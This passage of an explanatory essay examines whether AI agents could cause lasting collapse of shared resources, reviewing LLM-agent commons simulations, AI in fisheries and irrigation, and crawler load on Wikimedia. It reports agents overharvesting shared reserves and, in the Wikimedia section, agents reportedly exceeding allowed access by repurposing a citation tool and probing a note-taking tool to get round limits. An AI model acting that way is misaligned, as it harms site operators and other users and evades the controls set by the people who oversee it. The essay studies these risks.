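Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and the instructions of users who earned more. After about 2,000 rounds of copying, earnings settled at 91% in groups of four but only 15% in groups of 64. Some small groups happen to consist entirely of restrained players, who earn enough for others to copy them. This rarely happens in a group of 64. The exact results depend on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, but larger groups carried the greater risk in every version the researchers tried.

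The low earnings show that large groups depleted the resource. Because every new game started with a full stock, the earnings don't show how long the resource would have stayed depleted after harvesting stopped.

### An energy reserve that wears out

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) designed a resource that loses capacity under heavy use. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity user that has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, but can cut that need by up to 3 kWh. Each agent can store its surplus in a private battery or contribute it to a shared reserve, and can request power from the reserve at night. If the reserve runs short, each agent gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

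The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts with 30. It renews each day logistically, as in the simplest fish model, with a renewal rate $r$ and the reserve's current capacity as $K$. Renewal therefore peaks at $rK/4$, when the reserve is half full, and falls to zero when it is full or empty.

After using their own surplus, the four agents together still need 11 kWh a night. The researchers kept this demand constant and varied $r$ so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak renewal. They ran each condition ten times with each of three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3).

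Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this. Each agent saw its own supply, demand and battery charge, as well as the reserve's level, condition and expected renewal that day. It could not communicate with the others, see what they had taken, or look back at earlier rounds. The instructions told it to keep its own power supply going throughout the run. They warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agent to protect the reserve.

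The researchers measured the reserve's shortfall, the proportion by which it was below half its capacity, averaged over all rounds. A shortfall of 0 means the reserve never dropped below half, and 1 means it was always empty.

| Demand divided by peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
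| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| 1.2, more reasoning effort | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |
| 1.2, faster renewal and higher demand | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

The reserve shrank when demand exceeded peak renewal and held up otherwise. For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger shortfall than any run at 1.0. At 1.2 with low reasoning effort, 29 of the 30 runs effectively emptied the reserve. On average, this first happened in round 14 for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. Over 93% of the grid purchases came in the second half of the run.

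The agents could have kept the reserve with little restraint. At 1.2, demand exceeds the peak renewal of 9.17 kWh by 1.83 kWh a night. Each agent would have had to switch off about 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of its nightly demand, and slightly more once the reserve had worn a little.

### Impatience or missing information

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to test whether the depletion was avoidable. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four users to maximise their combined benefit. In the second, called open access, each user maximises its own benefit, given what the others do. Both count a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as twice as bad as one switched off. Both also use a discount factor, the value today of a benefit one round later.

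With a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks kept the reserve at or above half its capacity in all four main conditions, so selfish users could sustain it if they cared enough about the future. With a factor of 0.90, the planner still preserved the reserve, but open access produced shortfalls of 0.356 at 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2. These shortfalls are close to those the agents produced, so the researchers compare the agents to impatient optimisers, though they do not claim to have measured the models' discount factors.

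The planner result shows that the collapse was avoidable. The open-access result is less certain because the search for a stable set of policies was approximate and considered only users who behave the same way in every round. The calculations also assume that the game never ends, while the real runs lasted 24 rounds, but restraint would have left the group better off even in that time. By the researchers' measure, the group would have given up about 1 unit a round through restraint, or roughly 25 in total. Without the reserve from round 14, it would have lost at least 5.5 a round, or about 55 over the last ten rounds.

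A much simpler rule, in which each agent stores its whole surplus and requests everything else it needs every night, reproduces Grok's behaviour. Under the published equations, the four agents would request 1 kWh in the first round, when their batteries still hold charge, and 11 kWh in each later round. The table compares the result at 1.2 with Grok's ten runs.

| | Agents that always request all they need | Grok-4.3, average |
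|---|---|---|
| Requests in rounds 1–12, divided by peak renewal | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Round in which the reserve is first empty | 14 | 14.3 |
| Average shortfall | 0.58 | 0.576 |

The open-access benchmark with a factor of 0.90 follows the same path and empties the reserve in round 14. "Impatient optimisation" here means showing no restraint while the reserve lasts. Grok's agents could have behaved this way without weighing present against future benefits. GPT's and Gemini's agents emptied the reserve later, so they either held back somewhat or contributed more.

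The instructions may have contributed to the failure. Agents read that the renewable source provides "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". This is true only above half capacity. Below that, renewal falls as the reserve empties and stops at zero. An agent that relied on the description would expect a nearly empty reserve to refill fastest. It could see the current day's expected renewal but had no record of earlier days, so it could not notice a decline. The researchers acknowledge that a partial understanding of renewal, poor planning or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

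More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose shortfall at 1.2 fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's and Grok's shortfalls rose by amounts that could be due to chance. Gemini's average reserve still dropped below half its capacity. If the main problem had been too little time to think, all three models should have improved.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues had agents compete for industrial and military power while using up a shared biosphere. The researchers deliberately misled the agents by telling them that green energy helps the biosphere regenerate, when it only slows the loss. Restraint could not restore what the agents had used. The agents depleted the biosphere less when the researchers told them its current level and gave them a record of whether others had kept their word. This suggests that better information can reduce overuse even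 when agents wrongly believe that the resource can regenerate.

### Whether the reserve could recover

Heavy use and long periods near empty had reduced the energy reserve's capacity by 5 to 7 kWh on average by the end of the runs at 1.2. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe this as a loss measured at the end of the run and do not claim permanent physical destruction. Their equations allow capacity to recover, whereas compacted clay never regains most of its lost thickness. If the reserve stays above 30% of its capacity and nobody uses it, it regains 6% of the missing capacity each round, or half in about 11 rounds.

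While the reserve is empty, its capacity keeps shrinking by about 0.9% a round and it gains no energy from the renewable source. No run restored an empty reserve.

The agents could have restarted the reserve with a small contribution. If one agent contributed 1 kWh after a typical Grok run and nobody requested any power, the reserve would grow by about 60% a round at first and be half full again after about eight rounds. The agents could manage without it for that long, because each has a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh and only 7 kWh of nightly demand that it cannot switch off. The reserve therefore stayed empty because nobody contributed enough, or because others immediately requested whatever was contributed, and not because it had fallen below a threshold from which it could only decline.

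### Agents that write their own rules

The agents in the energy simulation could not propose a limit. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) let five agents write laws for a simulated lake based on GovSim. The agents proposed laws as short computer programs, tested them and voted on them, and any law that won a majority stayed in force. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round. An agent that caught less drew on its savings and dropped out permanently when they ran out.

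The fish left after each harvest doubled, up to the lake's capacity. In the abundant version, capacity stayed at 100, which allowed a sustainable harvest of 50. The five agents needed 35 in total. In a second version, capacity fell to 65 and the sustainable harvest to 32.5. In the third, which Rehm calls fatal scarcity, capacity fell to 56 and the sustainable harvest to 28, exactly enough for four agents.

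Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition, for 40 runs per condition. Under abundance, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. Under fatal scarcity, no runs did so without laws, and only one did with them. In the middle version, the share was 5% both with and without laws.

The gain under abundance is weaker evidence than it looks. On its own, it had a 3.5% probability of arising by chance, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the probability to 21%. The measure also counts a group as intact if its members voted someone out, as long as nobody starved.

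Under fatal scarcity, the agents often proposed removing a member but rarely approved it. Across all three versions, they passed only 1.6% of the exile laws whose preview named a victim. Rehm then took one such law and changed what the voters saw. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

In the scarce version, extra reasoning and a shared starting fund of 100 units each raised survival to 11 of 40 runs. All 11 groups that survived with extra reasoning removed members, while 10 of the 11 that survived with the fund kept everyone. Fishing communities have faced a similar choice between supporting people through a shortage and reducing the number who fish.

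The timing of a removal may also matter. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds survived without starvation, compared with one of six that waited until round 6 or later. These numbers are small, and healthier groups may have been better able to act early.

In Rehm's simulation, the lake's capacity shrinks on a fixed schedule, however carefully the agents fish. The simulation therefore tests how a group adapts to a worsening environment, as managers on St Pierre Bank have had to do, but not whether overharvesting itself keeps the stock low.

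### One trained manager

A single program that sets the whole catch can do much better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues trained one to manage a simulated fishery with random good and bad years. The best policy there is to catch all the fish in excess of a target stock and to stop fishing when the stock is below it. The program did not know the growth equation, but it learned to stop fishing below the target and left slightly more fish uncaught than the best policy would. Across 100 simulated fisheries, its results were indistinguishable from those of the best policy.

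The researchers also applied the trained program to the record of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. It would have set quotas below the actual catch every year and eventually closed the fishery, though nobody can tell whether the stock would have recovered. Their second example is an ecosystem with a tipping point, and they report that reinforcement learning can find highly effective solutions to such problems.

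A program can learn to avoid a tipping point only if its training includes one. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) trained harvest rules for walleye lakes in Alberta. Their simulation has realistic features, such as survey errors of about 10% and occasional years that produce 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. Optimised rules brought considerable gains. But the simulation, like the northern cod model, uses a Beverton–Holt curve, which cannot represent an Allee effect in recruitment.

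Carl Walters, a co-author, had earlier discussed with Kitchell whether a cultivation effect explained why some Alberta walleye had stopped producing young. If it did, a rule trained on this curve would underestimate the danger of letting the stock get very small. More training would not correct the error, because the program would only get better at managing a stock without a threshold.

The trained manager and the LLM agents differ in too many ways to compare directly. The manager controls the entire catch and can practise for up to millions of steps, collapsing the simulated stock as many times as it needs to learn. The LLM agents had to share a resource they had never managed before. Sharing alone does not explain the LLM agents' failure, because users in the open-access benchmark preserved the energy reserve when they gave enough weight to the future.

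### How much of the collapse the rules supply

In most of these simulations, the only lasting collapse is one that the designers wrote in as a cutoff:

| Simulation | How the resource grows | Permanent once | Recovery from just above that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérolat and colleagues | Faster where more apples remain | A patch is empty | Slow at first |
| Piatti and colleagues | Doubles each month | The stock is below 5% of its maximum | Four months from 6% to 96% |
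| Willis and colleagues | Nearly triples when very small | The stock is at zero | Fast if most players hold back |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Logistic | The reserve is at zero and nobody contributes | About eight rounds from 1 kWh to half full |
| Rehm | Doubles, up to a capacity that may shrink | The stock is at zero | Fast, up to the current capacity |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Does not grow | Agents use any of it | None |

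The orchard is the only simulation in which growth per head falls as the resource becomes scarce, as it does in an Allee effect. None of the LLM simulations has the kind of threshold suspected in cod, below which the remaining stock keeps shrinking even without any catch. A single cutoff is a reasonable simplification because it makes failure easy to measure. But a count of collapsed lakes then measures overharvesting, not how often overharvesting would cause lasting depletion in a real resource.

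The evidence of overharvesting is stronger. Overharvesting occurred in several independent simulations, with models from different companies, and in the energy simulation it occurred only when demand exceeded renewal. This evidence may not apply to the most capable current systems, because the GovSim models date from 2024 or earlier and most of the later studies used small, cheap versions of newer models. Larger models did better in GovSim, which suggests some of these failures will disappear as models improve. However, extra reasoning helped only one of the three models in the energy simulation, so greater capability may not be enough to prevent overharvesting.

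The agents might also have done better with more communication and information. The agents that shared the energy reserve could not talk, and neither could the programs that Willis and colleagues tested. Players in Stockholm could talk, and the Colombian fishers could make agreements, so the results do not show that AI agents manage a commons worse than people do. Some real systems may still resemble these simulations, because agents that draw on the same resource but are run by separate companies may have no way to negotiate.

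### A test of recovery

None of these simulations stops the harvest to test for recovery. The growth equation already determines whether the resource recovers without harvesting. An experiment would be useful for testing whether agents push a stock below a threshold they cannot see, and whether they leave a depleted stock alone long enough to recover.

A simulation could use the fish stock from the worked example with predators. That stock has a threshold at 39 thousand tonnes, but above 500 thousand tonnes it grows almost exactly like a plain logistic stock with no threshold. Researchers could give some groups of agents the stock with the threshold and others the logistic stock, each starting near its unfished size. After 30 simulated years of harvesting, the researchers would halt all catches for 20 years and then let the agents fish again.

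If both stocks had fallen to 27 thousand tonnes by the time of the halt, the logistic stock would be more than half rebuilt 20 years later. The other would have kept shrinking even without any harvest, which would be a persistent collapse caused by the agents. The final period of fishing would show whether agents let a partly rebuilt stock keep growing or deplete it again.

A second set of runs would have no enforced halt. Researchers would start some groups just above the threshold and others just below it, tell half of the groups where the threshold is, and let half of the groups talk. Just above the threshold, agents could save the stock if they stopped fishing, but recovery would take decades, so these runs would have to last much longer than 24 rounds. The agents would also need an accurate description of how the stock grows and a record of its past size. Otherwise, the researchers could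 not tell whether a group had ignored the danger or could not see it.

Researchers should repeat the same runs with simple programs that always take the same share of the stock, to show how much of the outcome is due to the growth rule and the starting level. In the energy simulation, a program with no restraint reproduces Grok's results almost exactly. Without that comparison, researchers could easily mistake a fixed habit for a decision about the future.

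## AI systems that draw on real shared resources

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, lists the depletion of shared resources among the ways groups of AI agents can fail. It argues that each agent can serve its owner well while the group ruins a resource that all the agents need. An agent may ignore sustainability unless its instructions mention it, and a company whose agents limit their use of the resource will lose out to companies whose agents don't.

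Their evidence for this failure comes from GovSim, earlier work on simulated learning agents, and hypothetical cases. In one of these cases, agents use up a shared pool of credits for an online service. In another, agents managing energy systems draw too much from a reservoir or a power line. Neither case documents deployed agents depleting a real resource, and the credits in the first reset every day, so the damage would last a day at most. The researchers also consulted companies in industries including online retail, insurance and finance, and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another, which is little evidence about fishing or farming.

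### Finding fish

Tuna gather under floating objects, so crews set rafts adrift with buoys that carry an echo sounder and a satellite link. Software, some of it using machine learning, estimates the tonnage under each raft from the echoes, and the skipper can head for the one with the most fish. The skipper and the boat's owner choose how much to catch, within any limits managers set.

Whether better searching harms the stock depends on the kind of limit. Fishing mortality (F) is roughly

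$$F = qE$$

where $E$ is fishing effort, such as days at sea, and $q$ is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. In the earlier worked example with predators, a large stock could support an F of 0.1 indefinitely but collapsed above 0.111. If software made each day at sea 20% more productive, the same number of days would push F from 0.1 to 0.12. A limit on days would not prevent the collapse. A suitable limit on tonnes would, because the boats would fill their quota sooner and go home.

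Better searching can also hide a decline. If software raises $q$ by 20% while the stock shrinks by 17%, the catch per day stays the same. Sonar misled scientists about northern cod in a similar way in the 1980s. The buoys could also help scientists, since they record where fish are absent as well as where fish are plentiful.

A higher catch from boats with these buoys would not show how much the machine learning contributed, because the buoys themselves save searching time. Measuring its contribution would require comparing similar boats with the same buoys but different software.

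### Watering crops

An automated irrigation system measures soil moisture and opens the valves when the crop needs water. The farmer still chooses the crop and how much land to irrigate, and those choices largely determine how much groundwater the farm uses.

Suppose a farmer pumps 600 millimetres of water a year onto a field, the crop uses 420, and the other 180 seep back into the aquifer, which therefore loses 420. A controller might cut pumping to 500 without harming the crop, but then only 80 would seep back, and the aquifer would still lose 420. The farmer would save energy but no groundwater. If he used the spare 100 millimetres to irrigate 20% more land, the aquifer's loss would rise by 20%. A limit on pumping would not prevent this, because he would be pumping as much as before.

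The savings are real where excess water evaporates or drains into salty ground. To tell whether they are real, researchers would have to measure water use across the whole basin, because a lower reading on one farm's meter could occur either way. Any lasting damage would come from the falling water level, through slow refill and compaction, whether a person or a program ran the pump.

### Advising on quotas

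In May 2022, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues wrote in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* that the use of reinforcement learning for environmental decisions was mostly proposed rather than put into practice. Their judgement is more than four years old, so it may not describe what fisheries departments do now. One of their main examples is the simulated fishery manager of Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, which set quotas to maximise the long-run catch.

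Much of the control over such a program lies with whoever defines its task. A program of this kind maximises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the catch in year $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the worked example, the stock never grows by more than about 11.1% a year. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.895, no steady yearly catch is worth as much as catching the whole stock at once, ignoring costs and changes in price. A program that learned its task perfectly would then destroy the stock.

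The designers also choose what the program can observe. Chapman and colleagues note that a program that tracks only the number of fish may recommend different quotas from one that also tracks the surrounding ecosystem. For northern cod, leaving out capelin could matter a great deal. Elected officials might keep the final say, but they would choose among options the designers had framed.

The researchers also ask who would be responsible if a stock collapsed while managers were following a program's advice. A court could find a company negligent only if the harm was foreseeable, which is harder to show when nobody can explain why the program recommended a given quota.

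### Crawlers on public websites

The capacity of public websites to answer requests is a shared resource, and automated programs already use a large share of it. Crawlers download many pages, often to collect training data for AI models. The companies that run them choose how much to request, although a website can try to block the crawlers.

Some of the most detailed figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

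The difference arises because people tend to read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which a main data centre has to supply. According to *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, slides from the internet standards body IETF, major news also makes the copies less useful, because editors keep updating the page everyone wants to read.

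Heavy background traffic leaves less room for such surges. Suppose a connection can carry 100 units and normally carries 40. A news event that adds 40 causes no trouble, but if crawlers have raised the normal load to 60, the same event fills the connection. Something similar happened after former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. Many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, network traffic doubled, and a few of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted the traffic.

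Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes many open-source software projects also struggling with aggressive crawlers. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web traffic, AI bots and open data* (2026) reports that traffic from AI bots and crawlers almost quadrupled in 2025, while total internet traffic grew by 19%.

Wikimedia may have contributed to its own problem. The Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that the foundation offers bulk copies of its text but had not done the same for its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to download it file by file. Mueller replied that crawlers also took material available in bulk, probably because their operators preferred one tool that works on every website. Bulk copies of the media files would therefore help some users but not end the problem.

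AI agents, as distinct from crawlers, appeared in Wikimedia's records in 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) attributes millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of searches of Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, to agents run by OpenAI. The foundation thinks the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the Wikidata search service in May. OpenAI told reporters that its own review had not verified this, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*.

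The requests were few compared with Wikimedia's total traffic. Even 10 million would be 0.04% of the roughly 25 billion page views it receives each month. But a database search can take far more computing than a page view, so a small number of agents could plausibly overload the search service without disrupting Wikipedia itself.

Fewer people may also be reading Wikipedia. In *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), an Arabic post on trends in Wikipedia use, the Wikimedia Foundation estimated that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to generative AI and social media. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reported a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI-written search summaries had cut visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure.

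### The argument for a persistent collapse

In these cases, software affects how people use shared resources, but none is a persistent collapse caused by AI. For AI agents to cause one, five things would have to be true of the same resource: agents control a large share of the harvest, together they harvest it faster than it renews, overuse can push it past a threshold or destroy its capacity, warning comes too late or nobody acts on it, and switching the agents off does not restore it.

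### Agents control a large share of the harvest

Bots account for most of Wikimedia's expensive traffic, but a crawler that follows fixed rules is not an LLM agent. Agents at sea and on farms also need equipment. Chapman and colleagues describe a robot submarine that finds crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kills them by injection, without a human pilot. It was designed to protect the reef from the starfish, which eat coral, and someone has to reload it after 200 doses. A fishing fleet run by AI would need boats, fuel and licences, and a government could refuse the licences.

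However, an agent can control a harvest without owning a boat. A single decision set the 2026 quota for northern cod at 59,000 tonnes, so a program whose advice the minister always followed would in effect set the whole commercial catch. If many governments used the same program, one mistake could affect many stocks at once. Reid and colleagues warn of such correlated failures when many agents share a design. The number of boats or pumps under direct AI control could therefore understate how much of a harvest depends on AI.

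### Their combined take exceeds renewal

The main evidence comes from simulations. LLM agents often depleted the GovSim lake and emptied the energy reserve when demand exceeded its peak renewal. Reid and colleagues add that restraint is a disadvantage under competition, so they don't expect voluntary limits to work.

Enforced limits are the obvious answer. A catch quota applies to a boat whether a person or a program steers it, and a meter can shut off a pump at its yearly limit. Reid and colleagues propose quotas, prices and automatic cutoffs for agents that share a resource. The limit has to be enforced outside the agent, because agents may look for ways around a written rule. Wikimedia believes some of the OpenAI agents edited the settings of a citation tool to fetch data from other websites through it. They also tried and failed to use a public note-taking tool for the same purpose.

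A limit can also be so strict that users have good reason to evade it. In 2025 Wikimedia asked crawlers to download media files at no more than 25 megabits a second. Its media collection held 144 million files, and if they averaged 4 megabytes each, a crawler that obeyed the limit would need almost six years to copy them all.

Competing programs do not always take more. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing software. The programs apparently learned, without communicating, to avoid undercutting one another. If fishing companies' software learned to keep prices high in the same way, it might limit catches, which would harm customers but leave more fish in the sea.

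### The resource has a threshold or a capacity that overuse can destroy

Aquifers whose clay can compact clearly meet this condition, and southern Gulf cod probably do. Neither depends on who does the harvesting, so AI agents could cause lasting damage without any unusual ability.

Many resources have no threshold beyond which they fail to recover, and the ones that automated systems use most heavily today renew very quickly. A server can answer new requests as soon as it has finished the old ones. Copying a Wikipedia article leaves it available to everyone else, so the articles are not a commons in the sense used here. The argument requires a single resource that has a threshold and is heavily used by automated systems, so evidence that bots dominate web traffic cannot be combined with evidence that cod have thresholds.

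The volunteers who write Wikipedia are a more worrying case. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue in *Mining the commons* that AI companies turn volunteers' unpaid work into proprietary models worth billions. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. AI systems could then shrink the group that maintains the articles without damaging any article directly.

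### Warning comes too late, or nobody acts on it

Automated activity can be hard to recognise. Around May 2025, Wikimedia noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human and came mostly from Brazil. After improving its bot detection, it found that much of the traffic in May and June came from bots built to avoid detection. It published its findings about OpenAI's agents in October 2026, five months after the outage they may have contributed to. Agents also act quickly, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure could spread before a person can intervene.

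AI could also provide earlier warnings. Scientists estimate the abundance of fish such as hake by sending sound through the water and identifying which echoes come from the fish. *An open-source, scalable and adaptable workflow for organizing echosounder data* (2026) describes a way to prepare these recordings for machine learning.

More accurate surveys could help scientists detect a shrinking fish stock sooner. If a hypothetical stock shrinks by 10% a year and each yearly survey is typically wrong by 20%, scientists need about six surveys before the estimated decline is twice its standard error, a common test of whether a trend is real. By then the stock has shrunk by 41%. If machine learning halved the survey error, four surveys would be enough, and the stock would have shrunk by 27%. The benefit would be smaller if the software made the same mistake every year, or if the surveys missed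 fish close to shore.

Even with earlier detection, managers still need to know what level is safe, and accurate data from a large stock may not show this. They also have to act on the warning. Canada took three years after its internal review to close the northern cod fishery.

An automatic cutoff would avoid that delay. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact trigger from the agents so that they cannot learn to stay just below it. But secrecy may discourage cooperation, since the German students cooperated much less when they didn't know where the threshold was. Managers could reduce that problem by announcing a safe quota while keeping the emergency trigger secret.

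### Switching the agents off does not restore the resource

A server overload ends when the traffic subsides. The congestion after Carter's death lasted about an hour, and even a long outage would not reduce the servers' capacity afterwards. But the money and staff time spent on the problem are lost. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) quotes a Wikimedia executive who says the foundation is already paying for the extra activity.

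Switching off the software might not stop the harvest in a fishery or an aquifer, because the boats and pumps would still be there and their owners would still have loans to repay. If people also stopped harvesting, recovery would depend on the condition of the fish stock or the aquifer's clay, as it does after any other overuse.

A loss of volunteers could last longer than an overload without being permanent. Suppose a website has 10,000 editors, and each year a fifth of them leave and 2,000 newcomers join. If visits fall by 8% and newcomers fall in proportion, 1,840 people join each year and the number of editors gradually settles at 9,200. If visits and newcomers then return to their old levels, the number of editors recovers without having to cross a threshold, but about a third of the shortfall remains after five years.

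A persistent collapse would require something like an Allee effect, in which each remaining editor attracts fewer newcomers as the group shrinks. This could happen because outdated articles drive readers away, or because too few experienced editors remain to help beginners. If a website lost 20% of its editors a year but gained only 15%, it would keep shrinking even after search engines sent readers back.

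Wikimedia's page-view figures cannot show whether this is happening, because they count readers, not editors. The foundation has signed data access agreements with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity and Mistral, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Wikipedia Monetizes AI Access as Big Tech Scales Data Use*. Payments from such companies can help cover server costs but do not replace the people who write the articles. To detect a threshold, researchers would need to track how many newcomers join and stay per active editor, and compare websites that lost similar shares of their readers but started with communities of different sizes.
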